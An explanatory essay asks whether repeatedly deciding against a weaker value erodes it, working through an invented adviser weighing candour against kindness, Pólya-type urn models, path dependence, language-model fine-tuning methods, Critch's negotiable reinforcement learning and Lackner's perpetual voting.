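# Does repeatedly settling conflicts between values erode the weaker ones?

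## What the question asks

Most agents, whether people, organisations or AI systems, hold more than one value, and eventually they face a value conflict, which is a decision where serving one value means sacrificing another. A doctor may have to choose between being honest with a patient and comforting them, and a city council may have to choose between cheap housing and green space. The agent chooses one value over the other and then goes on to face other decisions.

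The question is whether an agent that repeatedly decides against one of its values comes to care less about it. Each decision might weaken the value a little, making the agent more likely to decide against it next time. After many compromises, each reasonable on its own, the agent might no longer care about something it once cared about. Or the decisions might leave the value as strong as before. In everyday talk of values "wearing away", people conflate several different claims, which an invented case helps to distinguish.

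### An adviser with two values

Clients show an adviser their poems, business plans and cakes and ask what she thinks. She gives candour a weight of 0.6 and kindness a weight of 0.4. A value's weight is how much it counts in a conflict, and it shows in how often or how far the value prevails. Kindness is her minority value, meaning it has less weight than a rival value in the same agent. She multiplies each value's weight by what is at stake for it and follows the larger product. Candour therefore prevails when the stakes are equal, and kindness prevails only when the hurt at stake is more than one and a half times the benefit of plain speaking.

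A value can lose every conflict for years without becoming any weaker. Suppose kindness has a weight of 0.4 and a competing value has a weight of 0.6. If the stakes on each side vary at random between zero and a common maximum, kindness wins one case in three. If the stakes are always equal, it wins none, even though its weight is still 0.4.

Losing weight is a different event. If kindness drops to 0.3 and candour rises to 0.7, kindness wins only when the hurt is more than 2.3 times as great as the stake for candour, which happens in about one case in five if the stakes are random. Even at a weight of 0.05, kindness would win if the hurt were more than nineteen times as great, as when a trivial correction would devastate a grieving client. An adviser who has stopped considering kindness would miss that case too. Her weight for it may have reached zero, or she may have stopped asking whether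 her verdicts hurt and would still weigh kindness at 0.4 if reminded.

When values conflict in practice, often one gives way only partly to the other. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model of polite speech, first fitted to human data. In the model, a speaker balances informing the listener, pleasing the listener and appearing to be a certain kind of speaker. In the human experiment, people who had to be both informative and kind about a one-star cake turned to indirect phrases such as "not amazing". On a scale where 1 means a speaker wants to come across as purely informative and 0 as purely kind, people told to be informative scored 0.49 and people given both goals scored 0.36. Conflicts between candour and kindness therefore have measurable effects.

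### Path dependence, compounding loss and erosion

Erosion is a lasting fall in a value's weight caused by losing conflicts rather than by a good reason to care less about it. Compounding loss is a loss of weight that makes the next loss more likely or larger. Path dependence means that the end state depends on the order or outcome of earlier decisions, not only on the starting values and the facts. Each can occur without the other two.

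Suppose the adviser treats her first verdict on any kind of work as a precedent. The first poet is fragile, kindness narrowly wins, and she reviews all later poems gently. Had a sturdier poet come first, she would review them all bluntly. This is path dependence, but the weights of the two values haven't changed. When she reviews a business plan, for which she has no precedent, she still weighs the values at 0.6 to 0.4.

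Suppose she has no precedents and the stakes are equal in every case, so kindness always loses. Each loss makes her slightly less sensitive to kindness. The first lowers its weight by 0.05, the second by 0.025, and each later one by half as much as the one before, until the weight settles near 0.3. This is erosion, because the drop is lasting and only losing caused it. It does not compound, because kindness was already losing every case and each drop is smaller than the last. The order of the cases makes no difference, since they are all alike.

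Compounding can happen without erosion. After some blunt verdicts, clients write to tell her that they found her earlier softness condescending. She concludes that part of what she called kindness was worth less than she thought and lowers its weight to 0.37. The lower weight leads to more blunt verdicts, which bring more letters, and she lowers it again, to 0.31. She has a good reason for each reduction, even though the first helped cause the second. If all her clients feel the same way, she would have ended at the same weight whichever of them had come first.

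The worry behind the question is that erosion and compounding occur together, so that a weaker value loses strength for no good reason and at an increasing rate.

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, draws finer distinctions within the first of these ideas. He uses "path dependence" only for processes in which the order of past events matters. If the collection of past events matters but their order doesn't, he uses the anagram "phat dependence". The broader definition above covers both. He also separates the effect of history on the next outcome from its effect on the long-run pattern. In early Stuart England, eligible men took turns in elected office, so the last holder affected who held the seat next, but over time each man held it about equally often. Similarly, if an adviser alternated between blunt and gentle verdicts, her last verdict would predict her next one, but her long-run balance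 would not depend on how she began.

Page also shows that self-reinforcement is neither necessary nor sufficient for history to matter in the long run. If one option reinforces itself much more strongly than its rival, it takes over regardless of what happened in the early rounds. So evidence that candour gains from each win would not by itself show that kindness could have prevailed.

### When a fall in weight is a change of mind

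The definition of erosion depends on the phrase "a good reason to care less", so we need a way to test whether someone had such a reason. It makes more sense to look at how the change came about than at the result. An adviser whose kindness has fallen to 0.1 will probably think 0.1 is about right, but her former self would have disagreed.

A new fact can justify giving kindness less weight. For example, the adviser might learn that clients recover from blunt verdicts within a day and do better work afterwards. A better argument can also justify it, such as the argument that sparing an adult's feelings can mean treating him as a child. In such cases the adviser can name what changed her mind, it would have changed her mind even if she had never ruled against kindness, and she would restore the weight if the fact proved false or the argument failed. The change is erosion if the only reason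 she can give is that she has got used to being blunt.

The test is rough. A new fact often changes what is at stake in a case without changing the weight a value gets, but the choices that follow may look the same as if the weight had changed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) draws a similar line between people who learn more about what they already want and people whose values change through drift, volition or transformation. Philosophers also still debate which changes are legitimate, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In one long-standing proposal, reflective equilibrium, people adjust their principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit.

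Even with a perfect definition of erosion, a list of verdicts would not be enough to identify it. Suppose the adviser favours kindness in four of her first ten conflicts and one of the next ten. Repeated losses may have weakened it. But she may also have heard a good argument, the later cases may have depended more on candour, or her weights may have drifted for reasons unrelated to her decisions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes the same difficulty with people whose moral preferences shift over time. If they are working out what they think, an AI system that learns from them should give their later choices more weight; if the shifts are random, it needs a method that tolerates noise.

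Economists worked on this problem long before AI researchers did. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again, and Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, asks whether unemployment itself raises the risk or whether some people were always at greater risk. He pictures each person drawing balls from an urn, where a red ball means that the event happens. In one scheme, the urns differ between people but never change. In another, everyone starts with the same urn, and each red draw adds more red balls. In a third, the contents change at random, regardless of what the person draws. In all three, people who have drawn more red balls can be more likely to draw red again, but only in the second does a red draw raise the chance of later ones. Heckman calls this true state dependence and calls the pattern in the other two schemes spurious state dependence.

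In the adviser's case, a red ball represents a conflict that candour wins. The unchanging urn is an adviser who never cared much about kindness, and the randomly changing urn is one whose weights change at random, regardless of what she decides. In Heckman's data on married women's employment, past work did make later work more likely for women past their childbearing years, but estimates that controlled badly for differences between the women greatly overstated the effect. *How large looms the ghost of the past?* reports a similar bias from an experiment with the stag hunt, a game in which the players do best if all of them take a risky cooperative option. When the players' histories were assigned at random, a bad precedent did make cooperation harder to reach, but naturally occurring histories exaggerated the effect. A raw record of losses followed by more losses is therefore likely to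 make compounding look stronger than it is.

### Minority values and minority opinions

Many of the relevant experiments on language models measure minority opinions rather than minority values. A minority opinion is a view held by the smaller share of the people whose judgments train a model. If a hundred advisers all weigh candour at 0.6 and kindness at 0.4, kindness is a minority value for each of them, but there is no minority opinion because they all agree. If sixty advisers care only about candour and forty care only about kindness, the forty hold a minority opinion, but none of the hundred has an inner conflict.

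Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, study the second kind of case. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers, built training sets that mixed the groups' answers in eleven proportions, and counted how often the trained model sided with each group. If one group's answers disappear from the model's output, that output no longer represents part of the public, but this does not show that the model once held two values and that one of them eroded.

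The studies still bear on the question, because a model is trained only on replies, without information about the people who gave them. Either group of a hundred advisers could produce sixty blunt replies and forty gentle ones. How training affects the rarer kind of reply therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, how it might affect a weaker value.

### How developers fine-tune a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. If asked for the capital of France, a model at this stage may continue with more questions about capitals. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the choices involved with a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. Bluntness and warmth conflict here, because the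 model could simply tell the user to practise and stop overthinking, or it could acknowledge the stress first.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate finished replies that developers supply with prompts. Training adjusts the model so that each successive word of those replies becomes more probable. If most of the replies are blunt, the model learns to be blunt more often. Warm replies are then rarer in the training data, but nothing labels them as worse.

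Preference training is fine-tuning on comparisons or scores that say which responses are better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Training makes the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. It measures the change against a fixed copy of the model, called the reference model, and penalises straying from it. DPO does push down the probability of the rejected reply. Lambert notes that the chosen reply can also become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further.

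In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a scorer rates them, and training makes the better-rated kinds more likely. The scorer may be a reward model (a second model trained on human comparisons) or an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several replies to one prompt and rates each against the group's average. When nearly all the replies are alike, the model has little to learn from, and Liu and colleagues use this to explain some of their results. Because the scorer rates only what the model writes, a model that has entirely stopped writing warm replies can't be rewarded for them.

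Developers usually apply these methods in sequence. DeepSeek, for example, built its reasoning model R1 using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, then repeated both. Each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so a single sequence cannot reveal which stage caused a change.

The adviser settles each conflict by the weight she gives each value, but in all three training methods the developers' data or scorer determines which value wins. A value can therefore fade from a model because training repeatedly favors other values over it, even if the model's own decisions play no part.

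### What evidence would show compounding

A convincing test needs the same agent to face a series of conflicts. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews earlier work on how models rank their values and finds that none of it follows a conflict beyond a single response. Such work can show that a value such as kindness has a low weight, but not whether that weight falls as conflicts repeat.

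Researchers also have to measure the weight before and after each conflict, and in the same way each time. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared the priorities of ten models on an abstract questionnaire with their priorities in concrete dilemmas. For a typical value, about eight of the ten models shifted in the same direction. Broad, abstract values tended to rank lower in the dilemmas, and personal, practical ones higher. Researchers who used the questionnaire before a series of conflicts and the dilemmas after it would therefore find a change in values that the conflicts had not caused.

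The first adviser must also be compared with a second who sees as many clients and learns the same facts, but whose cases never involve a conflict between candour and kindness. If the weight on kindness goes from 0.40 to 0.38, 0.34 and 0.26 in the first adviser and stays near 0.40 in the second, the conflicts are causing the decline, and each fall is larger than the last. A path of 0.40, 0.37, 0.36 and 0.36 would suggest a loss that levels off. Measuring the weight may require posing conflicts, so both advisers should take the same tests. This problem is smaller with a language model, since researchers can test a copy and discard it.

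Murthy and colleagues come close to measuring what the question asks about. They tracked the weights models gave to informing and pleasing during preference training, testing each model at evenly spaced points. Their eight set-ups combined two starting models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method. If erosion compounded, the shifts would tend to start small and grow. But the training signal determined which value prevailed in these runs, and there was no matching run without conflicts, so the results don't show how an agent's own decisions affect its values.

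## Models of how winning one conflict affects the next

A mathematical model replaces the adviser with a rule that determines which value wins each conflict and how the win changes the weights. Anyone can run the model for as many conflicts as they like. The model includes no new facts or better arguments, so any lasting fall in kindness's weight counts as erosion.

The six rules below start with candour at 60% and kindness at 40%, and the stakes are equal unless stated otherwise. Where a rule adds units, the adviser starts with six units of candour and four of kindness, and a value's weight is its share of the total.

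| Rule | Which value wins | What a conflict changes | What happens to kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | The heavier | Nothing | Stays at 40% |
| Unit gains | The heavier | The winner gains one unit | 20% after 10 conflicts, 4% after 90 |
| Pólya's urn | Either, with a chance equal to its share | The winner gains one unit | 40% on average, but single runs settle anywhere |
| Squared urn | Either, with a chance that grows with the square of its units | The winner gains one unit | Ends with nothing or everything |
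| Percentage shifts | The heavier | Winner's weight × 1.05, loser's × 0.95 | About 8% after 20 conflicts |
| Fading shifts | The heavier | As with percentage shifts, but half the accumulated shift then fades | Settles near 38% |

### When the heavier value always wins

With fixed weights, kindness loses every conflict but never gets weaker. Under unit gains, candour grows from 6 units to 16 in ten conflicts while kindness stays at 4, so kindness's share of the total falls from 40% to 20%. After 90 conflicts, its share is 4%. This erosion slows with each conflict. The first lowers kindness's share by 3.6 percentage points, the tenth by about one point and the ninetieth by about 0.04, because each new unit is a smaller part of the total.

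Percentage shifts don't slow down like this, because the ratio of kindness to candour shrinks by the same 9.5% at every conflict. After 20 conflicts kindness is at about 8%, compared with 13% under unit gains, and after 90 it is below 0.01%.

So far the starting weights alone have determined the result. When the stakes vary, the order of the cases can also affect it greatly. Suppose the adviser follows the percentage rule and sees ten clients. Five are fragile, and for them the hurt is twice the benefit of candour. The other five are sturdy, and for them the hurt and the benefit are equal. If the fragile clients come first, kindness wins all five cases and overtakes candour. It then wins the sturdy cases too and ends at 64%. If the sturdy clients come first, candour wins all five cases and becomes about two and a half times as heavy as kindness. The doubled hurt can no longer outweigh it,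 so candour also wins the fragile cases, and kindness ends at 20%. This example combines path dependence, compounding and erosion.

### Pólya's urn

Real verdicts also depend on mood, wording and other accidents, so a model can leave the winner partly to chance. The oldest model of this kind, named after the mathematician George Pólya, dates from the 1920s. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn, then puts it back with another ball of the same colour. The adviser's urn starts with six candour balls and four kindness balls, and each draw settles one conflict.

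Kindness has a 40% chance of winning the first conflict. If it wins, its share rises to 5/11, a gain of 5.5 points. If it loses, its share falls to 4/11, a loss of 3.6 points. The loss is more likely but smaller, and the two cancel exactly:

0.4 × 5/11 + 0.6 × 4/11 = 0.4

The same thing happens at every later conflict, whatever the shares are by then, so the expected share stays at 40%. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale.

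Single runs differ widely from the average because the share in each run eventually settles at a random level. According to *Vertex-reinforced random walk on Z visits finitely many states*, that level follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are the starting numbers of balls, each divided by the number of balls a win adds. For the adviser they are 4 and 6, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.15. Kindness ends below 20% in about one run in twelve and above 50% in about one run in four. If she started with 60 and 40 balls instead, a single win would matter less and the standard deviation would be 0.05.

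Pólya's urn therefore produces path dependence without expected erosion. Losses even compound mildly, since losing the first conflict raises kindness's chance of losing the second from 60% to 64%. Kindness does erode in a run where it loses early and settles at 20%, but it gains in other runs, and the adviser has no reason at the outset to expect a fall.

In Page's terms the urn is phat-dependent, since three blunt verdicts and one gentle one leave the same balls in any order. But after enough conflicts, one value stays ahead for good. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) gives a general condition for this, which Pólya's urn meets.

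### When a lead counts for more than its size

In the squared urn, candour's chance of winning the first conflict is 36/(36 + 16), or 69%, instead of 60%. Gains and losses no longer cancel, so kindness's expected share falls from 40% to 39.2% after one conflict. Unlike in the unsquared urn, one value eventually wins every conflict from then on.

Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, set out the general test. Let F(k) be the pull of a value that has k units, so that its chance of winning is its own pull divided by the total pull of both values. If both values have the same pull function, one of them eventually wins every conflict when the sum

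1/F(1) + 1/F(2) + 1/F(3) + …

is finite. If the sum is infinite, both go on winning forever.

The reason is easier to see if the two values win independently, with an average wait of 1/F(k) before a value with k units wins again. The wins then arrive in the same order, with the same probabilities, as in the urn. With squares, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to a finite time. A value can therefore win infinitely many times in a finite period, and once one value does so, the other has no further wins in the urn. In Pólya's urn, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so both values keep winning.

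Early luck helps decide which value takes over. If candour starts at 6 and kindness at 4, an approximation that Gottfried and Grosskinsky quote gives candour about an 86% chance of taking over, and the exact figure is slightly higher. Kindness has about a 5% chance of taking over if candour wins the first conflict, and about a 29% chance if kindness wins it.

With a larger starting stock, luck matters much less. Starting from 60 and 40 units, kindness has about three chances in ten thousand under the same approximation. In *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, Oliveira (2018) proves more generally that if one side starts with more than half of a large stock, its share will very probably never fall much below its starting level. So if the adviser's values are already well established, the outcome under this rule depends less on history, but the minority value is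 also more certain to disappear.

The effect reverses when a lead in units gives a value a smaller lead in its chance of winning. If that chance depends on the square root of a value's units, kindness starts with 40% of the units but a 45% chance of winning. *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* reports that the shares even out over time in all such cases, so kindness's share rises towards 50% even though every win still strengthens the winner.

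A takeover can also be sudden. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) studies urns in which the two sides have different feedback. When the side with much stronger feedback takes over late, the other side typically wins most of the early rounds and then suddenly stops winning altogether. A long period in which kindness wins many of its conflicts is therefore weak evidence that it will keep winning them.

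### When shifts fade

Under the fading rule, kindness settles into a steady cycle, dropping to about 35% just after each loss and recovering to about 38% before the next. It still loses every equal-stakes conflict, but it gets no weaker from one cycle to the next.

The result depends on how much of the accumulated shift fades between one conflict and the next. Kindness settles near 21% if a tenth fades each time, but ends up with almost nothing if only a hundredth does. An adviser who faces one such conflict a month might keep a value that she would lose if she faced one every hour. Shifts in people seem to fade, whereas a language model in repeated training rounds starts each round from the result of the last.

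Fading also makes early draws matter less in the random models. *The Rescaled Polya Urn* (2019) studies an urn in which the effect of old draws shrinks by a constant factor at every step. The shares never settle, and the most recent draws have most of the influence. *A model for the Twitter sentiment curve* (2020) applies the same urn and notes that Pólya's original is the special case with no fading.

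Page describes a simpler version, in which each added ball stays for a fixed number of rounds and then leaves. The original balls remain, so the urn always contains both colours. Its long-run behaviour is the same whatever happened at the start.

The original balls are essential to keeping both colours in the urn. Page also describes an urn that starts with five balls of each colour, numbered from one to ten. Each round adds a ball of the colour drawn and removes the ball with the lowest number. The starting balls leave first, and eventually only one colour remains. Forgetting protects kindness if the adviser's weights drift back towards their original 60 and 40, but it can eliminate kindness entirely if those original weights also fade.

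Short studies may miss the fading of a verdict's effects. *Pólya Thresholds Graphs* (2026) compares the standard urn with one in which each addition lasts for a fixed number of draws. The two versions behave identically until that number has passed, because nothing has left the urn. If the effects of the adviser's verdicts last for 50 conflicts, a study of 40 conflicts would show no sign that they wear off.

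### Three conditions for compounding

The models suggest that repeated conflicts will drive out a minority value if winning increases the winner's weight, a heavier value wins disproportionately often, and the shifts last long enough to build up.

Winning could instead leave the values' weights unchanged or shift weight toward the losing value. In Page's Balancing Process, each draw adds a ball of the other colour. An adviser would follow this pattern if she felt guilty after each blunt verdict and so became a little more sensitive to kindness. Her two values would end up with equal weight, even though kindness started with less.

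If the winner of each conflict gains one unit of weight, as in Pólya's urn, a value's expected share of the total weight stays constant when its chance of winning equals that share. If weights change by a percentage instead, the weaker value's expected share falls even when it wins in proportion to its weight. Suppose kindness has 40% of the weight and a 40% chance of winning, and each conflict multiplies the winner's weight by 1.05 and the loser's by 0.95. After the weights are rescaled to total 100%, a win takes kindness to 42.4% and a loss takes it to 37.6%, so its expected weight is 39.5%.

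Pólya's urn protects kindness only if neither value has a built-in advantage. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that when one side has any such advantage, however small, its share tends to 100%. For example, the adviser's clients might bring cases that lean slightly towards candour, so that each candour ball is 10% more likely to be drawn than each kindness ball. Kindness would then dwindle towards zero, but very slowly, taking roughly 16,000 conflicts to fall from 40% to 25%. The three conditions are therefore sufficient for a minority value to fade in these models, but it can also fade without the second one.

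Even a large shift does little harm if it disappears before the next conflict, but tiny shifts can add up if they are permanent and conflicts are frequent.

### Increasing returns and the dispute over lock-in

Social scientists know these models mainly through the economist W. Brian Arthur, who used them to explain how one technology can drive out another. Gottfried and Grosskinsky trace the generalised urn to the mathematicians Hill, Lane and Sudderth.

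In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) models two technologies that improve as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. Two types of buyer, in equal numbers, arrive in random order, and each type naturally prefers a different technology. While adoption is roughly even, each buyer picks their natural favourite. But a chance run of one type can put its technology so far ahead that the other type prefers it too. From then on everyone chooses the leader and its advantage keeps growing, which Arthur calls lock-in. A small subsidy for the excluded technology would no longer change what buyers choose.

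The adviser could get locked into one style in the same way. Her fragile clients call for gentleness and her sturdy ones for bluntness. If practice makes each style easier, a chance run of sturdy clients could make bluntness so easy that she uses it on fragile ones too.

Arthur contrasts this with diminishing returns, where a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Buyers then switch to whichever technology is behind, and both survive. He adds that even when adoption makes a technology more attractive, the two may be able to share the market if the benefits of adoption level off. Likewise, if practice soon stops making bluntness any easier, both styles could survive.

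According to the Santa Fe Institute's profile *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected the economist's paper over six years. The *Economic Journal* eventually published a version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

Researchers dispute how often lock-in does real harm. Margolis and Liebowitz (1997), in *An Overview of Path Dependence*, divide path dependence into three degrees. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left for life. In the second, people come to regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew. In the third, they end up with a worse outcome that they could have avoided. Margolis and Liebowitz accept that the first two are common, but they doubt that markets often produce the third.

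Margolis and Liebowitz discuss a numerical example from Arthur's 1989 paper. Technology A pays 10 to its first adopter, and the payoff rises to 20 after a hundred adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 but rises to 34. Each newcomer looks at the current payoffs and chooses A, although B would pay more once it had over thirty adopters. Margolis and Liebowitz object that buyers who could see the whole table would choose B from the start. The owner of B could also cut the price for early adopters and recover the money later. A model that leaves out foresight and ownership shows only that lock-in could happen.

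They also challenge the standard examples. Economists have often cited the QWERTY keyboard as an inferior design that survived because typists had already learned it. Much of the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout came from its inventor, August Dvorak, who supervised the navy study that supposedly proved its superiority. Among videotape formats, Beta had a two-year head start but lost to VHS, which offered longer recording times. Vergne, in a conference paper, describes both cases as still contested.

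These objections apply only partly to values. An adviser who notices that each blunt verdict makes the next one easier can act early to prevent lock-in, as can a buyer who sees the whole table. But nobody owns kindness or stands to profit from keeping it in use, and Margolis and Liebowitz themselves accept that inferior outcomes may last where nobody owns the alternatives or can make a deal to adopt them.

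### Working out which rule an agent follows

Proving in a model that a rule is enough to produce compounding doesn't show that a person, a company or a language model follows that rule. The agent's record of decisions may not show it either, because different rules can produce the same record. When the stakes are always equal, for example, candour wins every conflict under fixed weights, unit gains, percentage shifts and fading shifts.

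Cases with unequal stakes can distinguish these models. After 20 conflicts, an adviser with fixed weights would side with kindness if the hurt were more than 1.5 times the benefit of candour. The threshold would be about 1.7 with fading shifts, 6.5 with unit gains and about 11 with percentage shifts. A single client for whom the hurt was four times the benefit would show whether lasting damage had occurred, but not whether unit gains or percentage shifts had caused it.

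When verdicts depend on chance, it is harder to tell whether winning a conflict changes an adviser's weights. Suppose the advisers in one large group all start with weights of 60 and 40 and follow Pólya's urn. In a second large group, each adviser's weights are fixed but differ from person to person, following the beta distribution that describes where the urn settles. Any given sequence of verdicts has the same probability in both groups, so nobody could tell them apart from their verdicts, however many advisers they observed or for however long.

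Heckman suggests looking at long individual histories to see whether a person's chance of an event changes from one stretch of life to another. That can work for the urn he describes, where only red draws add balls, but not for Pólya's urn, where draws of either colour add them. In that case, researchers would have to intervene, for instance by making candour win the first ten conflicts whatever the adviser would have chosen. If she follows Pólya's urn, kindness's chance of winning the eleventh falls from 40% to 20%. In the group with unchanging weights, it stays at 40% on average.

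## Fairness and efficiency when compromises are repeated

The rules in the last section describe how weights might change, while theories of compromise are about how they should change when one decision-maker has to serve several parties repeatedly. Two such theories reach opposite conclusions about which party should gain priority. One favors the party whose predictions turn out better, even though its rival may end up with almost nothing, and the other favors a party that has lost before.

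### An agent that serves two principals

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties, or principals, who build a machine to act for both of them. They might be people, companies or states. They want different things and disagree about how the world works. Each knows what the other believes, but neither changes their mind as a result. Before the machine starts, they agree on a policy, a plan for what it will do after every possible series of observations.

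The two principals want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. Each principal judges a policy by their own beliefs. If they share the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their benefits, with weights that never change. Critch shows that when their beliefs differ, fixed weights can fail to produce a Pareto-optimal policy.

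Critch and Russell (2017) explain this with a cake in *Servant of Many Masters*. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. If their robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet. A robot with fixed weights can't do as well for both. It would split the cake if Alice's weight lay between one third and two thirds, and outside that range it would give the same person everything, whatever the colour.

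Critch's theorem gives the general condition. After any series of observations, the machine should choose the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × B₁ + w₂ × P₂ × B₂

Here w is a principal's starting weight, P is how probable the machine's observations were under the principal's beliefs, and B is the benefit the principal would expect from the action.

A principal calculates the expected benefit of a policy by multiplying the probability of each possible series of observations by the benefit that would follow, then adding up the results. To maximize the weighted total, the machine must choose well for each series separately, with each principal's weight multiplied by the probability they assign to that series. A promise about red cakes is worth a lot to Alice and little to Bob, so both gain if he gives up red cakes and she gives up green ones.

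Suppose two principals start with equal weights, and one gives each observation a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.4. The ratio of their weights is 2 to 1 after one observation, 4 to 1 after two and 32 to 1 after five. By then the worse predictor has 3% of the total weight. If each observation had only two possible outcomes and the fifth had gone the other way, the principals would have given it probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, and the ratio would be about 5 to 1. The order of the observations doesn't affect the final ratio.

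The steady doubling resembles the percentage shifts in the last section, but here weight shifts because of predictions. A principal who lost all five decisions but predicted better would still gain weight. Both principals accept the arrangement because both expect to benefit. In the cake example, equal weights become 0.9 and 0.1 once the colour is known. Alice therefore expects her weight to average 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and Bob expects the same for his.

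*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes an agent of this kind and tests it on a simulated frozen lake. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five would slip. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent set off towards goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. Under the second principal's beliefs, those eight successes had a probability of only 17%, so the ratio of the weights had shifted about sixfold in the first principal's favour.

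In a slippery world, the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had assigned this zero probability, so that principal's weight fell to zero, and no later observation could have restored it. Desai and colleagues point out that a principal who sees the agent turning away may be tempted to end the cooperation.

Nor does Pareto optimality guarantee fairness. Critch notes that a policy of serving one principal and ignoring the other is also Pareto-optimal.

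### Whether values can be principals

Two principals with the same beliefs always give the same probability to what happens, so their weights stay fixed. An agent with several values can be in the same position. The adviser cares about both candour and kindness, but she has only one set of beliefs about her clients, and neither value comes with predictions of its own. By Critch's theorem, the weights on candour and kindness should therefore stay at 0.6 and 0.4, however often she decides against kindness.

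The answer changes if each value comes with its own forecast. Suppose the adviser gives a client a 0.8 chance of recovering from a blunt verdict within a day when she thinks as an advocate of candour, and a 0.4 chance when she thinks as an advocate of kindness. Five clients in a row recover. Treating the two values as principals would shift the ratio of candour's weight to kindness's from 1.5:1 to 48:1, leaving kindness with 2% of the total. But the recoveries should change only how much hurt she expects a blunt verdict to cause, and they give her no reason to care less about hurt when it does occur.

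Critch considers a similar interpretation, in which the weights are an agent's degrees of belief in a hidden fact that determines both how the world works and which values are correct. He calls this fact a fiction and notes that many people consider it an error to mix "is" and "ought" in this way. But he suggests that someone who reasoned like this might feel they were finding the answer to a moral question. An adviser could then mistake a fall in the weight on kindness for a justified change of mind.

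The theorem's other assumptions also fit a single mind poorly. Principals have a reason to honour a bet they made before seeing the evidence, but there is no such bet between the adviser's values. The theorem also assumes that principals keep disagreeing after they learn each other's beliefs, whereas one person can usually combine her evidence into a single forecast. A company whose departments disagree about the facts may have good reason to let the weight each one gets shift, but the theorem gives the adviser no reason to care less about kindness just because it has lost before.

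### Accurate traders and patient traders

Traders' wealth can change by the same rule as Critch's weights. According to the market selection hypothesis in economics, traders with accurate beliefs gain wealth at the expense of the others until those accurate beliefs determine prices. *The Market Organism* gives a simple case from Blume and Easley (2006), in which equally patient traders with the same attitude to risk repeatedly bet on which of two events will happen. In each period, the ratio between two traders' wealth changes in proportion to the probabilities they gave to the event that occurred.

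In this model, a trader with correct beliefs eventually owns everything. If nobody's beliefs are correct, the trader whose beliefs are closest ends up owning everything, and prices stay wrong. The losing traders never change their opinions, but they lose the money that gave those opinions influence.

When traders differ in patience, accuracy may not be enough. Suppose an event has a true probability of 80%. One trader knows this and values consumption in the next period at 95% of consumption now. Another thinks the probability is 75% but values next-period consumption at 96%. By Blume and Easley's formula, the second trader's patience outweighs her error, and the accurate trader's share shrinks towards zero. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) also shows that the hypothesis that markets favour accurate traders fails in incomplete markets, where traders can't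 bet on or insure against every event. A party that gains influence under such a process may therefore have done so through patience or lucky circumstances rather than by being right.

### Rules that compensate past losers

Five friends have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian. Lackner (2020) uses this example in *Perpetual Voting* to show that repeated majority votes can be unfair, because the friends would eat French food every week when it would be fairer to eat Indian food 40% of the time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes how, under majority voting, even a fixed group of 51% of voters gets its way in 100% of decisions.

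Lackner's solution, perpetual voting, takes account of who won earlier votes. One of his rules divides each voter's weight by one plus the number of votes they have won. The adviser could apply this rule to her values. Candour's claim would be 0.6 divided by one plus its past wins, and kindness's claim would be 0.4 divided by one plus its own. The value with the larger claim prevails, and candour wins ties. With equal stakes, ten decisions would go as follows.

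| Decision | Candour's claim | Kindness's claim | Which value wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Candour |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Kindness |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Candour |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Candour, on a tie |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Kindness |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.13 | Candour |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.13 | Kindness |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.10 | Candour |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Candour, on a tie |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | Kindness |

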